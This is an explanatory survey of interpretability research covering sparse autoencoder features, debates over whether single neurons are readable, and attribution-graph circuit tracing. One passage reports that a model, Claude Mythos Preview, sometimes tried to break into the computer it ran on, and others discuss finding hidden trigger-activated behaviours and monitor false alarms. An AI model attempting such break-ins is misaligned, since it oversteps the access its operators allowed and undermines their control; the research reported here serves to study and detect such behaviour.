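| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 4.2 million | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 33.6 million | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | most |

Fewer than 300 features were active in Sonnet on an average token. Some are quite abstract, such as one that activates on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and also on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tests this feature's effect by steering, which means setting its activation to an artificial value while the model runs. With the feature set far above its usual maximum, Sonnet produced an invented error message for correct code. With it set to a strongly negative value, Sonnet produced the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.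 Such tests matter because a description based only on activations might fit the text but be unrelated to the model's output.

These examples were easy to interpret by design, so they can't show how common good features are. In a random sample, Claude 3 Opus predicted the activations of 100 features significantly better, on average, than those of 100 neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored the descriptions of all 32,768 features in a dictionary for a much smaller model, Pythia with 160 million parameters. The score measured how well a language model could use a description to tell 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 that don't. The average was 0.72, while random guessing would score about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8 and a quarter below 0.62. Most descriptions therefore contain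 some useful information, but only a minority are accurate.

### What the dictionaries leave out

For Claude 3 Sonnet, reconstructions from the learned features account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Even a complete description of those features would therefore leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

A more telling test replaces the activations with their reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally and 4.0 with one layer switched off. If the loss is 3.21 with the reconstruction in place, the features recover 79% of the layer's contribution. Bricken and colleagues measured that share for their 4,096 features. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%, but it contains 256 features for every neuron in the layer, which makes it a much less compact description.

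The recovered share also fully counts features that nobody can describe. A stricter test would replace the features' activations with those a language model predicts from the descriptions alone. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features and a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

Even very large dictionaries lack features for some concepts that the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, yet *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mainly on how often it occurs in text. The researchers estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, about 80 times as many as they had. The missing boroughs may still be represented by combinations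 of features, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An explanation would then have to state the combination, and nobody would find it by searching the dictionary for a borough's name.

### Dictionaries that split and disagree

A larger dictionary also divides the concepts of a smaller one into several features, which researchers call feature splitting. San Francisco has one feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. In the one-layer model, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features. One responds to letters and another to digits. The third, which at first puzzled the researchers, responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that nobody had thought to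 look for. It also means that the number of features in an explanation depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two features had closely similar directions in both the encoder and the decoder (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular). For the small Pythia model, 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the others, and many of these had good descriptions. A single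 dictionary therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

In an earlier, more optimistic study, Bricken and colleagues compared features from two separately trained one-layer models and found a median correlation of 0.72 between a feature's activations and those of its closest counterpart. But their dictionaries were much smaller, and several features could share one counterpart. Paulo and Belrose find that agreement falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training. It is also higher with the older sparsity penalty than with a fixed limit on active features, so part of the disagreement comes from the type of autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still states that the share of features that persist between runs is often below 50%, and recommends that researchers report it with every dictionary.

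How much this matters depends on which features change. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the stable features contribute most to reconstructing activations and predicting text, while each unstable one has little effect and mostly responds to rare surface details. As a group, the unstable features of different runs cover much the same regions of the activation space. Instability therefore doesn't undermine claims about regions or about common, stable features, but it does cast doubt on the claim that a particular rare feature is a natural unit of the model. A convincing description of the feature doesn't prove that claim, since automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random networks.

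### When the description is wrong

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a real feature that, like the invented neuron described earlier, responds to both coffee and coffins. They used public feature dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers, and feature descriptions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They first reproduced Anthropic's basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

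Other features did not behave as their descriptions suggested:

- A feature in layer 29 with the description "references to coffee" also responds to "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral.
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", doesn't respond to "coffee" on its own but does respond to "cup of poison".
- A feature supposedly about climate change is active on almost 97% of all tokens.
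- Layer 18 has five features with descriptions that mention coffee. The researchers wrote ten terms to fit each description, and only two of the five lists activated the intended feature more than the other four.

Steering was also erratic. Strengthening a tennis feature slightly changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. With another coffee feature, a steering strength of 5 led to coffee, 6 led to tea, and 8 began to damage the grammar.

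Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so we can't infer a failure rate from them. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find should worry anyone who wants to use features as a safety control. That seems right for control, but the failures are weaker evidence about how much features can explain. The "coff" feature, for example, behaves consistently once its description names the letters instead of the drink. A better test would have exposed the error in the original description.

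### Agents that test their own descriptions

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that runs such tests. For each proposed description, a language model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the model under study. It then revises the description based on the errors, up to four times. The first description of one feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the revisions showed that the feature mainly responds to informal French. If several quite different descriptions do equally well, the system marks the feature as polysemantic. A second agent searches for features by comparing activations on, for example, Spanish texts with those on other texts.

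A revised description ranked highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the original competes against up to four revisions. With four revisions, all as good as the original, a revision would rank highest 80% of the time by chance. The agent also improves its descriptions using the same measures that the researchers use to rank them. The French example is more persuasive, because anyone can check what the original description missed.

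### Are features useful?

Even with better descriptions, dictionaries might not be worth the computation they require. According to a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods when researchers used them for practical work such as lie detection. The usual alternative is a linear probe. A researcher averages the model's activations on texts that involve a concept, then checks whether new activations point in the same direction. This requires no dictionary and far less computation.

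But a probe can find only a concept that somebody thought of beforehand. Bricken and colleagues give the base64 features as an example, since nobody would have searched for a feature that picks out encoded text. This is a reason to use dictionaries for exploration, even if probes are better at detecting a known concept. Researchers outside the large companies can now do this too. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists dictionaries for many open models, including the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose training text is also public.

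Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders in its safety work. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic researchers applied one to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on. They found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping to restrain it.

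## Can single neurons be described in words after all?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders mainly because single neurons seem too tangled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the first supposed case of superposition in an image model, and he started the OpenAI project that automatically described GPT-2's neurons in 2023. About 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure, while Cammarata puts the figure for a recent language model at roughly 90%.

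Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study a model's own parts without first training a second network to untangle them. They would also avoid a weakness of dictionaries, which only approximate the activations and leave out some of the computation.

### The cat and the car

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, this pairing is more or less arbitrary. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now contends that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If so, it detects a single feature, and people misread it because they were looking for objects.

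Almost any two objects share some shape, so finding a shared shape afterwards is weak evidence that the neuron responds to it. But researchers can test the V explanation. If it is right, a V on its own should activate the neuron at least somewhat, and covering the V in a cat's face should reduce the activation.

Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition in the 2020 paper. He and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in InceptionV1. They concluded that the network stored "car" among the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it by combining them in the right proportions. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no published one. Losing the main example leaves less evidence that trained image models depend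 on superposition, but it doesn't refute superposition itself, which researchers have also produced in tiny networks.

### How neurons grow

Cammarata offers what he calls recursive generalization as another explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings. During training, a neuron first learns one pattern and then adds related cases. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think them unrelated, but copies of the model saved during training show the connection.

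A neuron of this kind is easier to explain than an arbitrary mixture because each case has a reason for being there, though its description can still be long. The account is also better at describing neurons than at predicting them, since knowing that a neuron has grown from "iy" to "diy" doesn't tell us which branch comes next.

The main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret, and that the rest of the model is broadly interpretable. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, but the least interpretable neurons he could find had expanded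 to cover neighbouring concepts.

He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition should force a small network to combine more unrelated things in its neurons, but the neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts instead. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into several for specific cars. This is good evidence that a network short of neurons doesn't have to mix concepts arbitrarily. It is only indirect evidence about language models, because an image classifier has to sort photographs into fixed categories, and neurons for recognisable objects are an obvious way to do that.

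*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable. AlexNet predates the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits, so the two results are compatible, but his claim then applies only to networks of a certain design.

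### What counts as one job

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related cases. Around 7% do two related things, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

Poles exist because of the way many recent models, including the Qwen and Llama families, calculate a neuron's activation. They multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

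activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 4 and u · x is 2.5, the activation is about 9.8. If u · x is −2.5, it is about −9.8. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is close to zero whatever the sign of u · x. A neuron can therefore have large positive or large negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two separately.

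Counting poles separately makes the 90% easier to reach. A neuron that responded to French at its positive pole and to invoices at its negative pole would count as two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90% of poles had one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at both poles.

The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations occur in stories of other voyages and in texts about steam engines and other technology of the time. Suppose that such a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample, with a maximum activation of 10:

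| Activations counted | Tokens | What the texts are about | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 50 | the Titanic | one job |
| above 4 | 200 | the Titanic (50), other voyages (150) | one job with an offshoot |
| above 2 | 500 | the same, plus steam engines (300) | two related jobs |
| all | 1,000 | the same, plus unrelated texts (500) | not understood |

Taking the strongest tenth of the active tokens instead would give 100 tokens, half about the Titanic and half about other voyages. Cammarata writes that the share varies with the threshold, the depth of the layer and what counts as a single thing, such as equivalent idioms in two languages. He had removed the figure from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without a number. When he examined smaller samples more closely, counting strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

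Poor tools can also make a neuron seem harder to describe than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The software had missed this because it analyzed only the text before each token.

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the increase does not show how much clearer neurons have become. The 2023 project scored how well a short description predicted activations in GPT-2, whereas the 2026 audits count how many jobs a neuron pole has in a much newer model. A neuron can have a single job that nobody has yet described accurately enough to predict its activations.

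### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire next tested prediction, among other things, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Each feed-forward part of such a model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few experts for each token.

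The researchers first tested how many activations matter by running the model on text and, for each token, setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0 (using natural logarithms), it would rise by 0.058, and the probability the model gives the actual next token would fall by about 6% on a typical token.

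This is decent evidence that an explanation of one prediction can ignore most neurons. Different neurons are strongly active on different tokens, though, so it doesn't show that the model could do without 92% of them. An average can also change little even when predictions of a few difficult tokens, such as the result of a calculation, get much worse. The test measures only how many neurons matter, so it doesn't show whether anyone can describe them.

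Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found the Goodfire figure unusually low. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%. It also kept all of the model's shared expert, which is active on every token, but didn't count it.

| Model and method of counting | Share of active neurons kept |
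|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, selected experts only (Tigges and colleagues) | 7.8% |
| The same test, with the shared expert counted (inneratom-ai) | about 18% |
| The same model, all active neurons ranked together (inneratom-ai) | 12% |
| Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which has no experts (inneratom-ai) | 21.5% |

Keeping only the selected neurons raises the loss by 2.9% in every row. For the Gemma model, 21.5% of the neurons is about 286,000 per token. Explaining how it processes the five tokens of "The capital of France is" would mean covering about 1.4 million activations, which is much fewer than the whole network has but far too many for a person to read.

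inneratom-ai also questions where the selectivity of expert neurons comes from. In two other mixture-of-experts models, a standard clustering method that grouped the same tokens without the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness there came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is.

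### Grouping activations by what causes them

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many roles a neuron has. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later parts of the model used the result. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes", rather than starting from whether the texts had similar topics. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. When a neuron has more than one mode, it has only a few, though the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

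This partly avoids the argument over whether two topics are related, since the model's own connections determine the groups. But somebody still has to make an arbitrary choice about how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. The conclusions also apply mainly to strong activations. In the study, neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and descriptions were more precise for stronger activations.

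### How well do the descriptions predict?

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote its description. A separate language model, given only the description, then predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this test easy. Suppose that a neuron fires only on mentions of Colorado, and that a test uses 100 passages in which it fires and 100 in which it doesn't. Suppose also that 8% of random passages mention some place in the United States:

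| Description | The 100 other passages | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colorado" | random text | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| "places in the United States" | random text | 192 of 200 | 96% |
| "Colorado" | texts about other states | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| "places in the United States" | texts about other states | 100 of 200 | 50% |

On random text, a description that is far too broad does almost as well as the correct one. It fails only on near misses, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents wrote to test features. The 95% shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but not that they are precise.

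If someone used a description to monitor a model, most of the alarms could be false even if the judge were right 95% of the time. Suppose that the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and that the judge is 95% accurate both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

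In a harder test, the judge used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers removed the neuron's real activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and put in the predicted values instead. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have undone. If removing a neuron caused 100 units of damage and a perfect simulation could undo 80 of them, for example, the predicted values would undo about 58. The result covers only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

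Even so, this is the most informative of the numbers, because it tests how well the description can partly replace the neuron. Vague wording such as "places in the United States" would add activation where it doesn't belong and make the model's predictions worse. But the figure is for removing only one neuron. Replacing thousands of neurons with simulations at once might make the model much worse, because errors in one layer would affect the next.

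In the last test, a language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be very unlikely to lead to such text, but an incomplete one could. For example, if a neuron responds to the letters "coff", a text full of "coffee" might activate it that strongly even though the description left out "coffin".

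### What a neuron adds to the output

All these tests concern what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what the neuron does next. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, w, to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so a negative activation adds w in the opposite direction. To find which words w stands for, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

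A neuron in layer 28 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 shows why the output matters. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the evangelist who wrote the fourth Gospel (John), and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by those inputs, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This answers the worry that a single activation might push the model in several unrelated directions. The John neuron still fires for two reasons, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons fire for only one. The result may also depend on the lens, because a method that looks for words could miss any part of what a neuron adds that corresponds to no word.

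They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier researchers had worried that each layer might encode information differently, so that a description from layer 10 would be useless in layer 20. If the encoding mostly stays the same, one vocabulary can describe outputs in nearly the whole model.

Third, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In an invented example, a model could identify the capital of Poland using some neurons that raise the scores of Warsaw, Kraków and other Polish cities, and others that raise the scores of Warsaw, Paris and other capitals. Warsaw scores highest because it gets both increases, although no neuron stores "the capital of Poland is Warsaw". Each part of this explanation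 is easy to understand, but the whole is much longer than get_capital(X), the function to which Lv and colleagues compared the process in GPT-2 small.

Shone and Dunlap then tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as methods that need training. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, such as a response that only a secret trigger sets off.

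One of these applications concerns "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested only hide the knowledge, which remains in the model. Studying neurons helped them show how the training hides it. A practical advantage of working with the model's own parts is that a researcher can compare the same neuron before and after further training.

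### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if some neurons each respond to only one feature, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features without superposition, but if the features' directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features.

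Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The argument concerns well-trained models that use most of their capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

One reason is that the residual stream has to compress information much more than the neurons within a layer do. The neurons in all layers write to the same stream, so in Apertus 70B, 3,440,640 neurons share 8,192 dimensions, or 420 neurons per dimension, and the stream can't give each neuron its own. A single layer, by contrast, has 43,008 neurons, more than five times as many as the stream has dimensions.

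Another reason is noise. Suppose 300 features are active in the stream of Apertus, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Reading an absent feature should give 0, but overlap with the active ones produces a typical error of √(300 / 8,192), or about 0.19. That error may be tolerable once, but if the neurons also stored overlapping features, every layer would add more errors. Linsefors thinks the extra storage would probably not make up for the work of correcting them.

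Linsefors also cites a result from VPD, a method that divides a model's weights into components. The method yielded fewer working components in the feed-forward parts than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition. The idea that facts are spread over neurons for related concepts fits this view, because combinations of neurons can store more facts than there are neurons. If 200 neurons stand for countries and 50 for types of fact, there are 10,000 possible pairs.

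In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on the context. They agree with Linsefors that the residual stream is crowded, and they point out that this can mislead researchers even if every unit has a perfect description. Researchers can calculate how strongly one part of a model influences a later part by multiplying the vector the first part adds to the stream by the weights the later part uses to read from it. In a crowded stream, unrelated parts overlap by accident, so the result can suggest a connection that plays no useful role. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many apparent connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. An explanation based on the weights alone would include these connections.

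### How researchers responded

The essay drew wide attention, and one admirer called it the most important AI paper of the year. Several specialists were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of their comments to MIT Technology Review and elsewhere. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still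 an open question.

Goodfire's November paper partly answers the complaint that the essay was only a hunch, since it reports measurements that others can repeat. But its sparsity figures come from a single model with 35 billion parameters, so they don't test Cammarata's claim that he and his colleagues found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. On the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but objects that such results depend on the texts used for testing. People wanted interpretability because models might behave badly in unexpected situations, where a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may do something else.

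Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells products built on interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to tests from outside the company, which have had mixed results so far. Shone and Dunlap support the claim that neurons are readable, but inneratom-ai finds that predictions depend on more neurons than Goodfire's figure suggests. inneratom-ai is also preparing a labelling study to check the 90%.

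Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because describing a part is much easier than understanding what all the parts do together. If Apertus 70B had a perfect ten-word description for each neuron, the list would be 34 million words long and take more than a year of full-time work to read. There are 1.8 billion ways to pair a neuron in one layer with a neuron in the next, and the reader still wouldn't know from the list which of those pairs mattered for a particular answer.

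## Can one decision be followed through the whole model?

Researchers who study circuits try to find which of those connections matter for a particular answer. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together produce one behaviour. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Even if a researcher had a perfect description of every feature in the model and saw that the features for Dallas, Texas and capitals were all active, they couldn't tell from that alone how the model reached its answer. The model may first have placed Dallas in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned a direct association from texts that mention Dallas, capitals and Austin together, in which case the Texas features were active without contributing to the answer.

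### A model with readable parts

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to draw the connections behind a single output as an attribution graph. Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this purpose because they only rewrite the activations at one point in the model, and the signal still passes through feed-forward neurons between that point and the next.

A transcoder takes over the work of the feed-forward part. It reads the part's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features, so a researcher can follow a signal from feature to feature without going through the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output in layer 3, for example, is

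ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

where a₁ lists the feature activations in layer 1 and W₁→₃ contains the vectors that those features add in layer 3. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, with the reconstruction error summed over all layers.

| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Active per token, on average | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model with 18 layers | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
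| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The researchers then replaced all of the 18-layer model's feed-forward parts with the transcoder and had this "replacement model" predict text. Its top-ranked token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test left out the easiest tokens by including only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, the replacement model often chooses a different token, so it can't be trusted to explain any particular decision the original makes.

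The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's version of it. They also fix the factors by which the model rescales its vectors, and they freeze the attention patterns, so that each head takes information from the same positions, in the same proportions, as when the original model processed the prompt. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly, but the error terms guarantee this however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

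### Adding up the contributions

Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight. For a "say Austin" feature, which raises the score of that word, the sum might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
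|---|---|---|---|
| Texas features | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" features | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas features | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | | | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold here were 3, removing the contribution from Texas would lower the input to 2.5 and make the feature inactive.

The researchers trace influence over several steps by multiplying the shares at each step. The Texas features supply 2.0 of the 4.5 total input to "say Austin", or 44%. If the Dallas features supply 70% of the input to the Texas features, the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 0.70 × 0.44, or 31% of the input to "say Austin". The direct path from Dallas accounts for another 11%. The researchers measure how much a feature matters by adding up all the paths from it to the output.

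Error terms have no inputs, so a path that reaches one ends there. In an example graph that Ameisen and colleagues give for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the inputs to the parts that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt. These gaps compound, so if a fifth of the input at every step is error, an explanation accounts for 64% after two steps and 51% after three.

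### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper from Anthropic, traces the Dallas prompt. In its graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model say the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin". Both possible explanations are therefore partly right, because the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

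The researchers tested the two-step path by changing features inside Haiku. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire led to "Constantinople", although places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention. A learned association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento", so this is strong evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step and uses it. The experiment doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes.

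### Making a graph small enough to read

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning program keeps only the parts and connections that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues compare four pruning settings on one prompt, for which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is again the share of the important parts' inputs that the graph accounts for, but everything pruned now counts as error.

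| Features and other parts kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group similar features by hand. In another acronym prompt, about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the first letter matters for the acronym, so they treat the three as one. They group features because individual ones are often too specific. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

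The published diagrams show groups of this kind and omit much of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the output the diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect a maths problem. So nobody knows how much of the model's computation the simple Dallas diagram covers.

Cross-layer features also simplify the graphs, but can make them less accurate. One prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. Cross-layer features reduce this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it omits how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another from layer to layer. If the original model also strengthens them this way, the shorter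 graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

### Checking the graphs against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. For pairs of features, they switched off the earlier one and compared the effect on the later one with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a reasonable guide to which features affect which.

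The corrected replacement model matches the original less reliably over many layers. Researchers made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They can therefore become large when a decision takes shape over dozens of layers.

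The tests of individual circuits are also fairly lenient. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and choose the layers where this has the largest effect. They then check mainly whether other features and the output move in the expected direction, although a graph makes much more exact predictions. Because attention patterns stay frozen, the tests would also miss any effect that works by redirecting attention.

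### When tracing fails

In the companion paper, Anthropic's researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Circuit Tracing* includes several of the failures.

Frozen attention accounts for some of them. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model took information from that position, which is presumably that "Aunt" came just before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but omits the more important step, how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

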